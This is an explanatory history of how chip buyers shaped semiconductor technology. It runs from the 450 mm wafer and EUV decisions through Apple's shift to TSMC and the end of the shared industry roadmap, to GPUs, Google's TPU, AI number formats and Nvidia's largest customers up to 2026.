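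ASML paused its 450 mm work later that year. Its spokesperson told Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK* that the project was not dead and that the decision was up to customers. Intel's €553 million became available for other research. Chiang remembers Intel giving up the day after the meeting, but SemiWiki reports that Intel withdrew in 2014 and that TSMC left the consortium in 2016. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reports that the consortium closed at the end of 2016 and that its members concluded the timing was wrong.

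### Why one project succeeded

Money is part of the explanation. Ellis had asked chipmakers to show they were serious by contributing substantially to suppliers' research, and Intel did so for ASML. But its contribution was only about 3 percent of the estimated cost of 450 mm. A factory needs a complete set of machines, and most of the other suppliers faced the same costs as before. EUV needed new masks and chemicals, but chipmakers could introduce it for a few layers of a chip and leave most of the factory's equipment unchanged.

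ASML's case suggests that paying a supplier isn't enough to get a technology finished. Intel offered ASML twice as much for 450 mm as for EUV in the same contract, but ASML finished only EUV. Larger wafers gave ASML no cost saving to offer chipmakers, while EUV gave it a product without competitors, priced at more than three times the average for its new machines in 2013.

The buyers also had more reason to stay together on EUV than on 450 mm wafers. All three wanted the finer patterns EUV would allow, and none could expect to keep up for long without them. Larger wafers would have helped whichever company was biggest, so TSMC had a reason to leave, and without TSMC, suppliers could not expect enough orders.

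Both EUV and 450 mm wafers had cheaper alternatives, but the alternative to EUV became steadily less attractive. Chipmakers could keep using DUV by splitting each pattern over several exposures, which helped delay EUV for years. ASML estimates that by the 7 nm generation this took 34 lithography steps, compared with nine for EUV. The alternative to 450 mm wafers, building more 300 mm factories, remained good enough. Ellis calculated that wafer processing made up only about 15 percent of a microprocessor's price, so even a 30 percent saving on processing would lower the price by less than 5 percent.

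Weak demand for chips may have mattered more than any of this. SemiWiki reports that Intel withdrew because its factories were underused and its new building in Arizona, Fab 42, stood empty. A company with spare capacity doesn't need machines that produce twice as much. According to DV Hardware, the equipment analyst Dan Hutcheson also cited the industry's modest growth and suppliers' experience of the move to 300 mm wafers.

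Slow growth was much of the reason suppliers resisted, so the effects of demand and resistance are difficult to separate. Suppliers had agreed to pay for 300 mm in the mid-1990s, when Intel expected to need two new factories a year. At that rate of growth, capacity would have increased by 77 percent soon enough. But TSMC turned against 450 mm before Intel's reported withdrawal, and if Chiang's memory is right, it did so because of its rivals, not a lack of orders. Chipmakers also kept paying for EUV through the same slow years. When a worldwide chip shortage began in 2020, manufacturers responded by building more 300 mm factories.

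## Smartphones, contract manufacturing and the end of the shared roadmap, 2005–2016

In the mid-2000s mobile phones became the fastest-growing market for chips, and by 2017 smartphones outsold PCs five to one. Phone makers wanted as much computing as a small battery could support. Apple designed its own processors and chose who would manufacture them. In the same years the industry gave up its shared roadmap, largely because so few companies could still afford the factories the roadmap planned for.

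### Performance per watt

A desktop PC has a fan and plugs into the wall, so its processor can use 100 watts. The final edition of the roadmap, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0* (2015), allows an entire phone 4 watts. At that rate, a 5.5 watt-hour battery, about the capacity of the iPhone 5's, would run out in under an hour and a half.

Engineers can get more work from each watt by lowering the voltage. Switching energy depends on the voltage squared, so cutting the voltage by 30 percent roughly halves the energy. Transistors then switch more slowly, so designers compensate by running more of them in parallel. Phones are also idle for most of the day, and idle transistors leak current. Foundries therefore offered low-power versions of their processes, with transistors that leaked less but switched more slowly. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International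 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Explores Next 15 Years of Chip Technology* (2014) identifies phones and similar devices as the reason designers' main goal changed from performance to lower power.

Buyers of PC and server chips, as well as phone makers, were behind this research. Khan describes a set of changes called "equivalent scaling", which replaced some of the gains that shrinking transistors alone no longer gave. One was a new insulator under the transistor's gate, thick enough to stop most electrons from tunnelling through. Another was the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and so shuts off the current more completely. Intel introduced the insulator in 2007 and the FinFET in 2012, both in PC and server processors, which had already run into limits on heat.

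Phones had a clearer effect on what designers put on a chip. PC makers had built their machines around standard processors and memory, but phone makers and their suppliers used systems-on-chip, which combine a processor with circuits for graphics, video and other tasks. A circuit built for one task uses less energy than a general-purpose processor doing the same work, and moving data within a chip uses less energy than moving it between chips. General-purpose processors covered less than 20 percent of the area of an iPhone chip, according to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018).

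Phones were also short of space for circuit boards. ITRS estimated that the number of chips in a typical phone fell from 12 in 2010 to 7 in 2014, but that the phone still needed 59 square centimetres of board. It set the limit at 60 square centimetres, based on the iPhone 5, and projected that a phone would need 103 square centimetres and 8.5 watts by 2029 if engineers found no better methods. It proposed remedies including thinner packages and stacked chips. PC makers had been almost absent from the roadmap committees, but the industry now used one customer's product as a benchmark for its research.

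### Intel and the first iPhone

Before the iPhone went on sale in 2007, Apple wanted Intel to supply a chip for it. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, explained why Intel did not in a 2013 interview quoted in Stratechery's *Paul Otellini's Intel*. Apple would pay a certain price and "not a nickel more", which was less than Intel expected the chip to cost. Otellini did not believe that volume could make up the difference. The cost forecast was wrong, and the volume was 100 times what anyone had expected. Stratechery infers that the chip belonged to XScale, Intel's line of low-power processors, because Intel's PC processors could not have fitted in a phone.

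The learning curve gives a rough idea of the cost savings Intel missed. If costs fall by 20 percent each time output doubles, as Irwin and Klenow found for memory, making 100 times as many chips cuts the unit cost by about 77 percent. But Apple had never sold a phone, and Intel had no reason to plan for that volume. NASA had paid high prices for its first small orders, so Fairchild could profit from them whatever happened later, while Apple's offer was attractive only to a supplier that expected the iPhone to sell well.

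Apple turned to Samsung for its processors. In 2008 Apple bought the chip design company P.A. Semi and brought design in-house. The iPhone 5 of 2012 used the A6, the first processor with a core Apple designed itself, according to AppleInsider's *Intel chips could have powered first iPhone, CEO Otellini says*. Samsung still manufactured Apple's processors in 2013, although the two companies were by then rivals in phones.

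### Apple's move to TSMC

Apple needed a manufacturer that did not compete with it. Fortune's *How TSMC convinced Apple it would be a trustworthy partner* (2023) credits Terry Gou, the founder of Foxconn, which assembled iPhones, with introducing Apple to TSMC. Gou was a family friend of TSMC's Morris Chang and sat in on some of the early negotiations. Liberty Times dates the start of the partnership to 2010.

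TweakTown's *TSMC founder Morris Chang interviewed* reports that Apple paused its chip-making talks with TSMC to consider Intel, which already made the processors for its Mac computers. Chang went to see Tim Cook at Apple, who told him not to worry because Intel did not know how to be a foundry, according to the transcript in iClarified's *TSMC founder explains how it won Apple's chip business*. Chang added that none of Intel's customers he knew in Taiwan liked it. This is the winning side's account, but Intel's transistors were more advanced than TSMC's at the time, so Apple must have had reasons other than transistor technology for choosing TSMC.

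TSMC's first processor for the iPhone was the A8 of 2014, made on its 20 nm process. At TSMC's 30th anniversary event in October 2017, Apple's chief operating officer, Jeff Williams, said that TSMC had prepared by investing $9 billion and having 6,000 people work around the clock to get a factory in Tainan running in 11 months. He explained that Apple wanted the newest technology in quantities normally available only from an established one, and that it could not prepare a backup plan at such volumes (MacRumors, *Apple's Jeff Williams Speaks About Artificial Intelligence and More*, 2017).

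Apple used two manufacturers for the A9, its 2015 phone processor. Samsung made some on its 14 nm process and TSMC made others on its 16 nm process. The two versions differed in size because a modern chip design has to fit the rules of a particular factory. Apple therefore had to have the same processor laid out twice, whereas a buyer in the 1960s could insist that a second company learn to make the same part. Apple gave the A10 of 2016 to TSMC alone.

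The A10 also used a new package, TSMC's Integrated Fan-Out (InFO). A conventional package mounts the chip on a small circuit board, called a substrate, which connects the chip's closely spaced contacts to the more widely spaced ones on the phone's main board. With InFO, TSMC embeds the chip in moulded plastic and builds thin layers of wiring directly on the chip's surface and out beyond its edges. This removes the substrate and makes the package thinner, with memory still stacked on top. InFO met the demand for thin phones. TSMC had developed the method itself, and Apple provided the market, with orders that took InFO straight to very large volumes.

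### How much TSMC owed to Apple

According to Apple, TSMC invested $9 billion, and the two companies had shipped more than 500 million chips by October 2017, which comes to about $18 a chip. TSMC could also use the factory for other customers, which would lower that figure. The investment looked enormous to TSMC in advance, but it was small for each iPhone sold. StationLM, summarising an interview with Chang, reports that TSMC borrowed to help pay for the 20 nm capacity.

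It is less certain that TSMC needed Apple to stay at the leading edge. Pat Gelsinger argued that it did in Stratechery's *An Interview with Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger*, crediting Apple's volumes and technical demands with making TSMC a viable leading-edge foundry. But Gelsinger was running a competitor and had an interest in attributing TSMC's success to its choice of customer. TSMC had also invested heavily in its 28 nm process, and was selling it to other chip designers, before Apple's processors arrived. GlobalFoundries, which had no customer of Apple's size, gave up on the newest processes in 2018, which fits Gelsinger's argument but could have had other causes.

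Apple's orders probably made TSMC build new capacity sooner and on a larger scale than it otherwise would have. Nothing in these accounts shows that Apple chose the design of TSMC's transistors. Apple could decide what its processors did and which foundry made them, while TSMC had to develop processes that its other customers could use too. Smaller fabless companies could also design their own chips, but they had far less influence over when TSMC built factories.

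### Why the shared plan ended

By 2015, few chipmakers were left for a roadmap to coordinate. Khan cites VLSI Research figures showing that the number of companies with leading-edge factories fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015. Thompson and Spanuth count differently and find a drop from 25 in 2002–03 to 4 in 2014–16.

Companies left mainly because of the cost of staying. Thompson and Spanuth put the price of a next-generation factory at about $7 billion. Factory and process-development costs together had been rising by about 13 percent a year, while the chip market grew by about 5 percent. At those rates, the cost of a new generation doubles relative to the market about every nine years. The remaining companies could cover the increase by taking over the sales of those that left, but only a limited number of times.

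Phones made up for some of this by adding volume, but Khan notes that phone makers kept most of the profit from smartphones, and that phone chips sold for much less than PC and server processors made with similar technology. From 2013, companies also presented data showing that the cost per transistor was rising on processes below 28 nm, though Intel said its own costs were still falling.

With fewer companies to share the cost, joint research shrank. Full membership of the SRC, the industry's fund for university research, had already been falling since the early 1990s. The SRC increasingly let members direct their money to projects of their own choosing. Companies also hired outside laboratories, such as Belgium's IMEC, as contractors. A company could still get the research it needed this way, but competitors learned less from it. Competitors had once gained much from IBM's work on copper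 wiring. IBM spent decades on the research, and within a few years companies that had done none of it were using copper too.

SEMATECH and the SRC stopped supporting the roadmap after the 2013 edition. The Semiconductor Industry Association sponsored one more edition, dated 2015 and released in July 2016. According to HPCwire, the association said that research needs and technical challenges were changing and that industry leaders wanted new ways to advance research. The association would continue to set research priorities with the SRC.

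### "More than Moore" and the IRDS

The roadmap had already begun to divide into "More Moore", which meant continuing to shrink transistors, and "More than Moore", which meant adding other functions to chips, such as sensors and radio circuits. Khan traces the second idea to European researchers in the late 1990s, while IEEE's *What is the IRDS?* dates both terms to a 2005 white paper. Moore's law had given every chipmaker a similar target, but medical sensors and phone radios have little in common that a shared schedule could cover.

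A third branch, "Beyond CMOS", looked for a replacement for the standard transistor. The roadmap covered more than 20 candidates from 2001 onwards, but none proved suitable. Six American chipmakers started the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative in 2005, with some federal and state money, to find a successor by about 2020. Its budget averaged about $20 million a year, a tenth of SEMATECH's annual spending in its first decade. Neither phone makers nor chipmakers could buy a device that did not yet exist, and no single company could expect to keep the benefits of such basic research to itself.

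In 2012 the roadmap's organisers decided to start with products such as phones and data centres and work out what these would require of chips. The engineering society IEEE took over this approach in May 2016 with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), led by Paolo Gargini, who had long led the ITRS. The IRDS looks 15 years ahead and covers cloud computing, phones and connected devices as well as manufacturing. IEEE was still updating it in 2025. According to SEMI, a packaging group continued its own roadmap. The chipmakers' trade association no longer paid for a common plan.

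### Thompson and Spanuth's argument

For decades, buyers of general-purpose processors financed improvements that also benefited other users. Better processors attracted new buyers, whose purchases financed the next improvement. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle can also reverse. When general-purpose processors improve slowly, some users switch to specialised ones. Fewer customers are then left to pay for improvements to general-purpose processors, so progress slows further and more users have a reason to switch.

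Their model asks when a user should switch. It compares one specialised chip with the series of general-purpose chips that the same money would buy over time. The user should switch if

S ≥ ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

Here S is how many times faster the specialised chip is than today's general-purpose chip, λ is the yearly improvement in general-purpose chips, and T is how many years the series lasts. The right-hand side is the average speed of that series, compared with its first chip. Thompson and Spanuth calculate T as

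T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κ × N))

where m is the number of years a user keeps each general-purpose chip, F is the fixed cost of developing the specialised chip, κ is the cost of making one chip and N is the number of specialised chips produced. They assume that manufacturing makes up half the cost of a general-purpose chip, and set m at 4 years, F at $30 million and κ at $50.

Suppose a company makes 167,000 specialised chips. Each costs $230, made up of $50 for manufacturing and $180 for its share of the fixed cost, while a general-purpose chip costs $100. The same money therefore buys 2.3 general-purpose chips, enough for 9.2 years of use. If general-purpose chips improve by 48 percent a year, as they did from 2000 to 2004, their speed over those 9.2 years averages about ten times its starting level, so the specialised chip must be ten times as fast to be worth buying. If they improve by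 8 percent a year, as they did from 2008 to 2013, the specialised chip needs to be only about 1.5 times as fast.

The slowdown also made specialised chips worthwhile in much smaller quantities:

| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed at 48% yearly improvement | Chips needed at 8% yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

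The smallest quantities are too optimistic. At 27,000 chips, each one costs as much as 11.6 general-purpose chips, so the model assumes that the user keeps it for about 46 years. The results also depend on the 8 percent figure, which measures performance for the money. A standard test of speed alone showed gains of 22 percent a year after 2005, and at that rate the maker of 167,000 chips would need them to be almost three times as fast as general-purpose ones. Rewriting software, at an estimated $11 per line of code, makes it more expensive to switch and to switch back. In all these cases, though, users have more reason to leave general-purpose chips when those chips improve more slowly.

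Foundries limit the damage because specialised and general-purpose chips can use the same manufacturing process. This sharing is the main way the foundry model still spreads the benefits of a large buyer's spending. TSMC's 7 nm process reached iPhones in 2018, and AMD used it for PC and server processors the following year. Apple's phone orders therefore helped pay for progress in the general-purpose chips that Thompson and Spanuth expected to fall behind.

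Some specialised chips also have many uses. Graphics processors were designed to draw images, but researchers have used them for molecular simulation, oil exploration and neural networks. Cloud companies rent out these processors and Google's specialised AI chips, so small users can use specialised hardware without having enough demand to justify designing a chip. Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge both points but still expect some users to lose out, including businesses that run transaction databases. Two withdrawals from the same bank account can't safely go through at the same moment, so a processor that does thousands of calculations in parallel helps little.

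## From graphics chips to Google's TPU: the first AI accelerators, 2006–2022

Graphics processing units (GPUs) became the standard chips for neural networks, although people who played computer games had paid for most of their early development. By the 2010s some large buyers wanted chips that the market did not offer. Google designed its own, and the US Department of Energy paid chipmakers to do research before it ordered its next supercomputers.

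### Why neural networks suit graphics chips

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as turning negative results into zero. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, so it needs a million multiplications each time it runs. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other's results, so a chip with enough multipliers can work on all 1,000 at once. Training (adjusting the weights until the network gives good answers) and inference (using the finished network) both take this kind of arithmetic.

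A conventional processor (CPU) can run almost any program well, but control circuits take up much of its area, and it works through instructions largely in order. A game repeats the same short calculation for millions of pixels, so designers of graphics chips (GPUs) used that area for many simple arithmetic units instead. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) illustrates the difference with a network that recognised cats. Google used 16,000 CPU cores for it in 2012, and a year later another team solved the same problem with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

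Engineers had built special chips for neural networks long before this. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes 25 workstations from 1995 with a custom chip for speech recognition. They ran neural networks 25 times as fast as an ordinary workstation and trained them 20 times as fast. Hooker explains that such projects were short-lived because custom chips cost too much to develop without a consumer market. Speech researchers needed fast chips, but there were too few of them to pay for a second and third generation. GPU makers had enough customers who played games to keep improving their chips every year.

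### CUDA, a bet ahead of demand

Researchers first used GPUs for neural networks around 2004, when they had to express their calculations as graphics operations. Nvidia, a leading GPU maker, set out to make this unnecessary with CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs to do general calculations. Nvidia unveiled CUDA in 2006 and released the software in 2007, according to BTW Media.

CUDA needed extra circuitry, which Nvidia included in the GeForce cards it sold to gamers. Wccftech reports that the company expected no return from these customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recalled in an interview quoted by OnMSFT that CUDA raised costs by 50 percent when the gross margin was 35 percent. On $100 of sales, costs would have risen from $65 to $97.50, leaving almost no gross profit. This is hard to take literally for the whole company, but the expense was evidently large. Huang also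 recalled Nvidia's market value falling to about $1.5 billion, though the 2008 financial crisis would have lowered it anyway.

Demand alone does not easily explain CUDA. Gamers supplied the money but had not asked for the feature, and the researchers who wanted it had little to spend. Mowery and Rosenberg's criticism suggests looking for an order, price or specification as evidence of demand, and CUDA had none of these. Nvidia did hope for future customers. theGeek's *How Did Nvidia Survive the CUDA Crisis 20 Years Ago?* quotes Huang's reasoning that the technology might one day go into workstations and supercomputers, where margins could be higher. Texas Instruments had also developed its integrated circuit in the hope of orders, but it knew that the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. Nvidia was guessing about a market that hardly existed, and most of the customers who eventually made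 CUDA valuable were not the ones it had in mind.

Fortune (2024) describes Nvidia's whole history as building technology that had no market until the technology created one. But people tend to remember the bets that paid off. IBM's superconducting switches were also ahead of demand, and they never made it into a product.

Nvidia sold CUDA even to people who did not need it, so any student with a gaming card could write CUDA programs. Those programs kept working on later Nvidia chips. Huang said in 2026 that it had taken 20 years to build up the hundreds of millions of GPUs and systems that run CUDA, according to Computer Weekly. A competitor therefore had to offer software as well as a fast chip.

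### The hardware lottery

Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but CPUs were too slow at matrix arithmetic to train networks with many layers. Most AI researchers at the time worked on programs that applied logical rules, which suited existing computers and programming languages. Neural networks became widely accepted only after GPUs became available.

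If Hooker is right, video game players influenced AI research without knowing it, because they paid for chips that were good at one kind of arithmetic and researchers turned to ideas that used it. Hooker thinks more specialised chips will strengthen this effect. One example is the capsule network, which was designed to correct weaknesses in how standard networks recognise rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on accelerators. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Chips designed for transformers could discourage work on alternatives that may turn out to be better, such as text diffusion.

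The capsule network shows that unusual ideas are expensive to test, but not that this one would have succeeded on other hardware, which Hooker acknowledges is hard to know. Researchers in 1989 also lacked large data sets as well as plentiful computers, and Jouppi and colleagues credit the revival of neural networks to both.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that researchers can influence hardware too. It advises them to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would help create a market for those chips. But Hooker says a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and cites an estimate that chips are worth making only if they will be used for more than three years. A good algorithm can attract a chipmaker's attention, but someone still has to promise to buy the chip. In the 2010s a few companies both invented the algorithms and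 bought the chips.

### Google's first TPU

Google considered putting special chips in its data centres as early as 2006. It decided against them because the few programs that would benefit could run on spare capacity at almost no cost. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition neural networks would require Google to double its data centres, which would be very expensive with ordinary CPUs.

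Google first tried field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a customer can rearrange after manufacture, but those available could not compete with GPUs. It then designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of GPUs. The team designed, tested, built and installed the chip in 15 months, and Google was using it by 2015. The first TPU handled only inference, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

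Its central part is a grid of 256 × 256 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit whole numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The chip first loads one weight into each unit. Input numbers then move across the grid, one unit at each tick of the clock, while the sums move down it. The chip therefore reads an input from its internal memory once and uses it in 256 multiplications, which saves a lot of energy. If a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, the peak rate at 700 MHz is

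65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

The designers made room for so many units partly by leaving out features that help a CPU run varied programs. Control circuits took up only 2 percent of the chip. Using whole numbers also saved space, because an 8-bit whole-number multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel server CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU that Google was using at the same time. They tested six neural networks representing 95 percent of the inference work in Google's data centres. The figures below are per chip.

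| | Intel Haswell CPU | Nvidia K80 GPU | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured power when busy (watts) | 145 | 98 | 40 |
| Memory bandwidth (billion bytes a second) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Requests a second on one common network, answered in about 7 ms | 5,482 | 13,461 | 225,000 |
| Average speed on Google's mix of work | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The TPU was thus about 15 times as fast as the GPU and 29 times as fast as the CPU. On individual networks, it ranged from 1.2 to 71 times the speed of the CPU. Part of the advantage came from the time limit. GPUs are most efficient when they collect many requests and process them together, but people using voice search expect a quick answer. With a limit of about 7 milliseconds, the GPU reached only 37 percent of its best rate on that common network, compared with 80 percent for the TPU.

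Google couldn't publish what it paid for chips, so the comparison uses performance per watt in place of cost. Counting the whole server's power, the TPU did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the GPU and 17 to 34 times as much as the CPU. Excluding the power used by the host CPUs, it did 25 to 29 times as much as the GPU and 41 to 83 times as much as the CPU. The CPU figures are too favourable to the TPU, because Google ran most of the CPU tests with slower floating-point arithmetic. One network ran about 3.5 times as fast on the CPU after engineers converted it to 8-bit numbers, and the same gain on all six networks would cut the 41–83 range to 12–24. All but one of the many people who wrote the paper had also worked on the TPU, but even the lower figures are large for two chips of the same period.

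The TPU spent much of its time waiting for data from memory. On the common network in the table, it handled 200 requests together, so it used each one-byte weight 200 times per fetch. Each use took two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Memory supplied 34 billion bytes a second, which limited the TPU to 34 billion × 200 × 2, or 13.6 trillion operations a second. Google measured 12.3 trillion, about 13 percent of the peak. To keep the grid fully busy, the TPU would have needed to use each weight about 1,350 times. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the type of memory used in the K80 would have made the TPU about three times as fast. Memory suppliers could therefore help AI buyers as much as the designers of arithmetic units could.

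### Why large buyers began designing chips

Google knew better than any supplier what its chips had to do. Nine papers at the main computer architecture conference in 2016 described accelerators for neural networks, and all nine concentrated on convolutional networks, the kind that had won image-recognition competitions. Outside researchers had responded to the demand they could see, but convolutional networks made up only about 5 percent of inference work at Google, the largest buyer.

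Google's size also mattered. Hooker's figure of $30–80 million is small next to the cost of doubling Google's data centres, and Google could count on using the chip in large numbers. Its engineers also wrote neural networks in TensorFlow, Google's own programming framework, so they could move them to the TPU without persuading anyone else to switch. A chip company would have had to find customers and support all their programs.

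Nvidia soon offered fast 8-bit arithmetic too. Its P40, released in 2016, could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second at a rated 250 watts, compared with 92 trillion at 75 watts for the TPU. Google had revealed the TPU only that May, too late to have much effect on the P40's design. Google therefore got fast 8-bit inference perhaps a year or two early, and with much less power. The TPU's 28 nm process was the same generation as the K80's, so the improvement came from architecture rather than better transistors.

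Other cloud companies made different choices. Microsoft installed FPGAs in its data centres at about the same time, because it could also reprogram them for search and networking. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and announced an inference chip, Inferentia, in 2018 and a training chip, Trainium, in 2020.

### Smaller numbers

Neural networks usually tolerate small errors in arithmetic, so AI users got more from each chip by using shorter numbers. Scientific programs often use 64 bits for a number, and AI researchers had mostly used 32. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the fraction's length, counting one bit that isn't stored. Shortening the fraction from 24 bits to 8 cuts the area to about a ninth. Shorter numbers also need less memory and take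 less time to move.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number after 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 8 | 23 | 1.0000001 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 5 | 10 | 1.001 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 1.008 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | 448 |
| 8-bit E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 | 57,344 |
| 4-bit E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |

The older 16-bit format, FP16, caused trouble in training because some corrections to the weights are too small for it to represent. Google's AI research group, Google Brain, devised bfloat16 to avoid this problem. It keeps the range of a 32-bit number but gives up precision, so that the next number after 1 is 1.008. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), by researchers at Intel and Facebook, simulated the format on tasks including speech recognition and product recommendation. The networks performed as well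 as they did with 32-bit numbers, in the same number of training steps and without retuning. *Leveraging the bfloat16 Artificial Intelligence Datatype For Higher-Precision Computations* (2019) even suggests that the rounding helps networks cope with new data.

Chipmakers took the lead on 8-bit floating point. IBM researchers proposed training with it in 2018, and *Efficient Post-training Quantization with FP8 Formats* (2023) traces the variants that followed over the next four years. Nvidia, Arm and Intel published a joint specification in September 2022. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and for the values passed between layers, and E5M2, which has a wider range, for the corrections made during training. *Unit Scaling* (2023) mentions a rival proposal from Tesla, which both used and designed chips.

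Different buyers needed different number formats. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023), from the phone-chip company Qualcomm, found that 8-bit floating-point units were 50 to 180 percent less efficient than 8-bit integer units, and that integers were at least as accurate for most networks. Those are good reasons to prefer integers in a phone, which only runs trained networks, but they matter less to a company that trains networks.

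Microsoft, another large buyer, worked on formats in which a group of numbers shares one scale. In 2020 it published Microsoft Floating Point, which *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) cites as a forerunner. In the 4-bit microscaling format that *MXFormer* (2026) uses, 32 values share an 8-bit scale, so each value takes (32 × 4 + 8) / 32 = 4.25 bits. Every value is the scale multiplied by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. If one value in the group is very large, the scale has to be large too, and small values round to zero. *MXFormer* therefore still does the most sensitive calculations in bfloat16.

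AI users were well placed to influence this research because they had the networks on which to test a new format, and because a new format requires changes only to a chip's architecture. But chipmakers proposed much of the 8-bit work themselves, so buyers were only partly responsible for it.

### The Department of Energy pays for research first

The US Department of Energy runs supercomputers for nuclear weapons research and other science. In 2011 it asked companies how they might build, by 2019 or 2020, an exascale computer (one that does 10¹⁸ calculations a second) that would use no more than 20 megawatts. In *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey*, Loh, Schulte and colleagues (2023) recall that the department was concerned that commercial priorities would not produce the technology in time. The department therefore paid for research years before it ordered the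 machines.

| Programme | Year | Federal funding ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| FastForward | 2012 | 62.5 |
| DesignForward | 2013 | 25.4 |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | 99.2 |
| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | 10 |
| PathForward | 2017 | 258 |

The Department of Energy (2017) awarded the PathForward contracts to AMD, Cray, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM, Intel and Nvidia. The companies had to pay at least 40 percent of the cost, which brought the total to at least $430 million over three years. Federal spending ended up higher than planned. Kothe (2025), in *Exascale Computing Project*, puts it at more than $280 million over four years and reports that the companies completed all 267 milestones.

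In return for their share, the companies kept the intellectual property. An official quoted in the Exascale Computing Project's *"Forward" Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* said the Department of Energy wanted technology that was "first of a kind but not one of a kind". IBM likewise told VentureBeat that exascale work had to lead to viable commercial products. Unlike the Pentagon in its VHSIC programme, the department encouraged commercial sales, and its own laboratories bought the computers.

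Several results reached products. AMD studied how to design a GPU that did not have to draw graphics, and removed the circuits needed only for that. This work led to its CDNA line of accelerators for science and AI. CDNA chips went into Frontier, which in June 2022 became the first computer officially to pass exascale. It did 1.1 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second on 21.1 megawatts, or 19.2 megawatts per exaflop. This met the efficiency target, but two years late. HPE's Slingshot network, which Cray had begun, connects all three of the department's first exascale machines. One of them, Aurora, also uses Intel's DAOS storage system.

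AMD's more unusual ideas did not get into Frontier. AMD had planned to put processors inside memory chips, use light to carry data between packages, and add a large second level of memory that keeps its contents without power. The first two were not ready in time. With the extra memory, the department's programmers could not reliably predict which data needed the faster level, and AMD came to doubt that such memory would be commercially viable. Later versions of AMD's design reused parts from its ordinary server processors.

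The companies' comments suggest that PathForward mainly changed the timing of their research. Nvidia's director of architecture said the programme gave the company a mandate to work immediately on technologies it had been considering for the future. These remarks come from the programme's own account, and nobody knows how long the companies would otherwise have waited.

By then AI was a larger commercial opportunity than supercomputing. Kothe, who had directed the wider exascale project, estimates that it spent less than 5 percent of its money on AI. He calls this a missed opportunity, along with the lack of a second PathForward. AMD shifted toward AI faster. Smith, Loh and colleagues (2024) write in *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* that demand for machine learning steered the company's plans for its second exascale chip, the MI300A. AMD kept each compute unit's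 rate of 64-bit matrix arithmetic, which many scientific programs need, the same as in Frontier, but doubled the 16-bit rate and added 8-bit floating point at 16 times the 64-bit rate.

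## Cloud companies and AI developers as the largest customers, 2023–2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, cloud companies and AI developers wanted more accelerators than the industry could make. Nvidia's data-centre sales rose from $22.6 billion in the quarter ending April 2024 to $107.6 billion in the quarter ending October 2026. A few very large customers account for most of these sales, and some have obtained faster memory, earlier delivery dates and chips of their own design. Getting enough chips has been harder than getting these concessions, because the customers depend on a few suppliers, who are even fewer than the customers themselves.

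### Who buys from Nvidia

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 93 percent of it from data centres. Hyperscalers, the companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta that run very large data centres, paid $60.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises paid $47.5 billion. Earlier figures from Nvidia show how the split has moved:

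| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) | From hyperscalers ($ billion) | From others ($ billion) | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 22.6 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 48% |
| October 2025 | 51.2 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 69% |
| January 2026 | 62.3 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 68% |
| April 2026 | 75.2 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 57% |
| July 2026 | 89.0 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 55% |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 56% |

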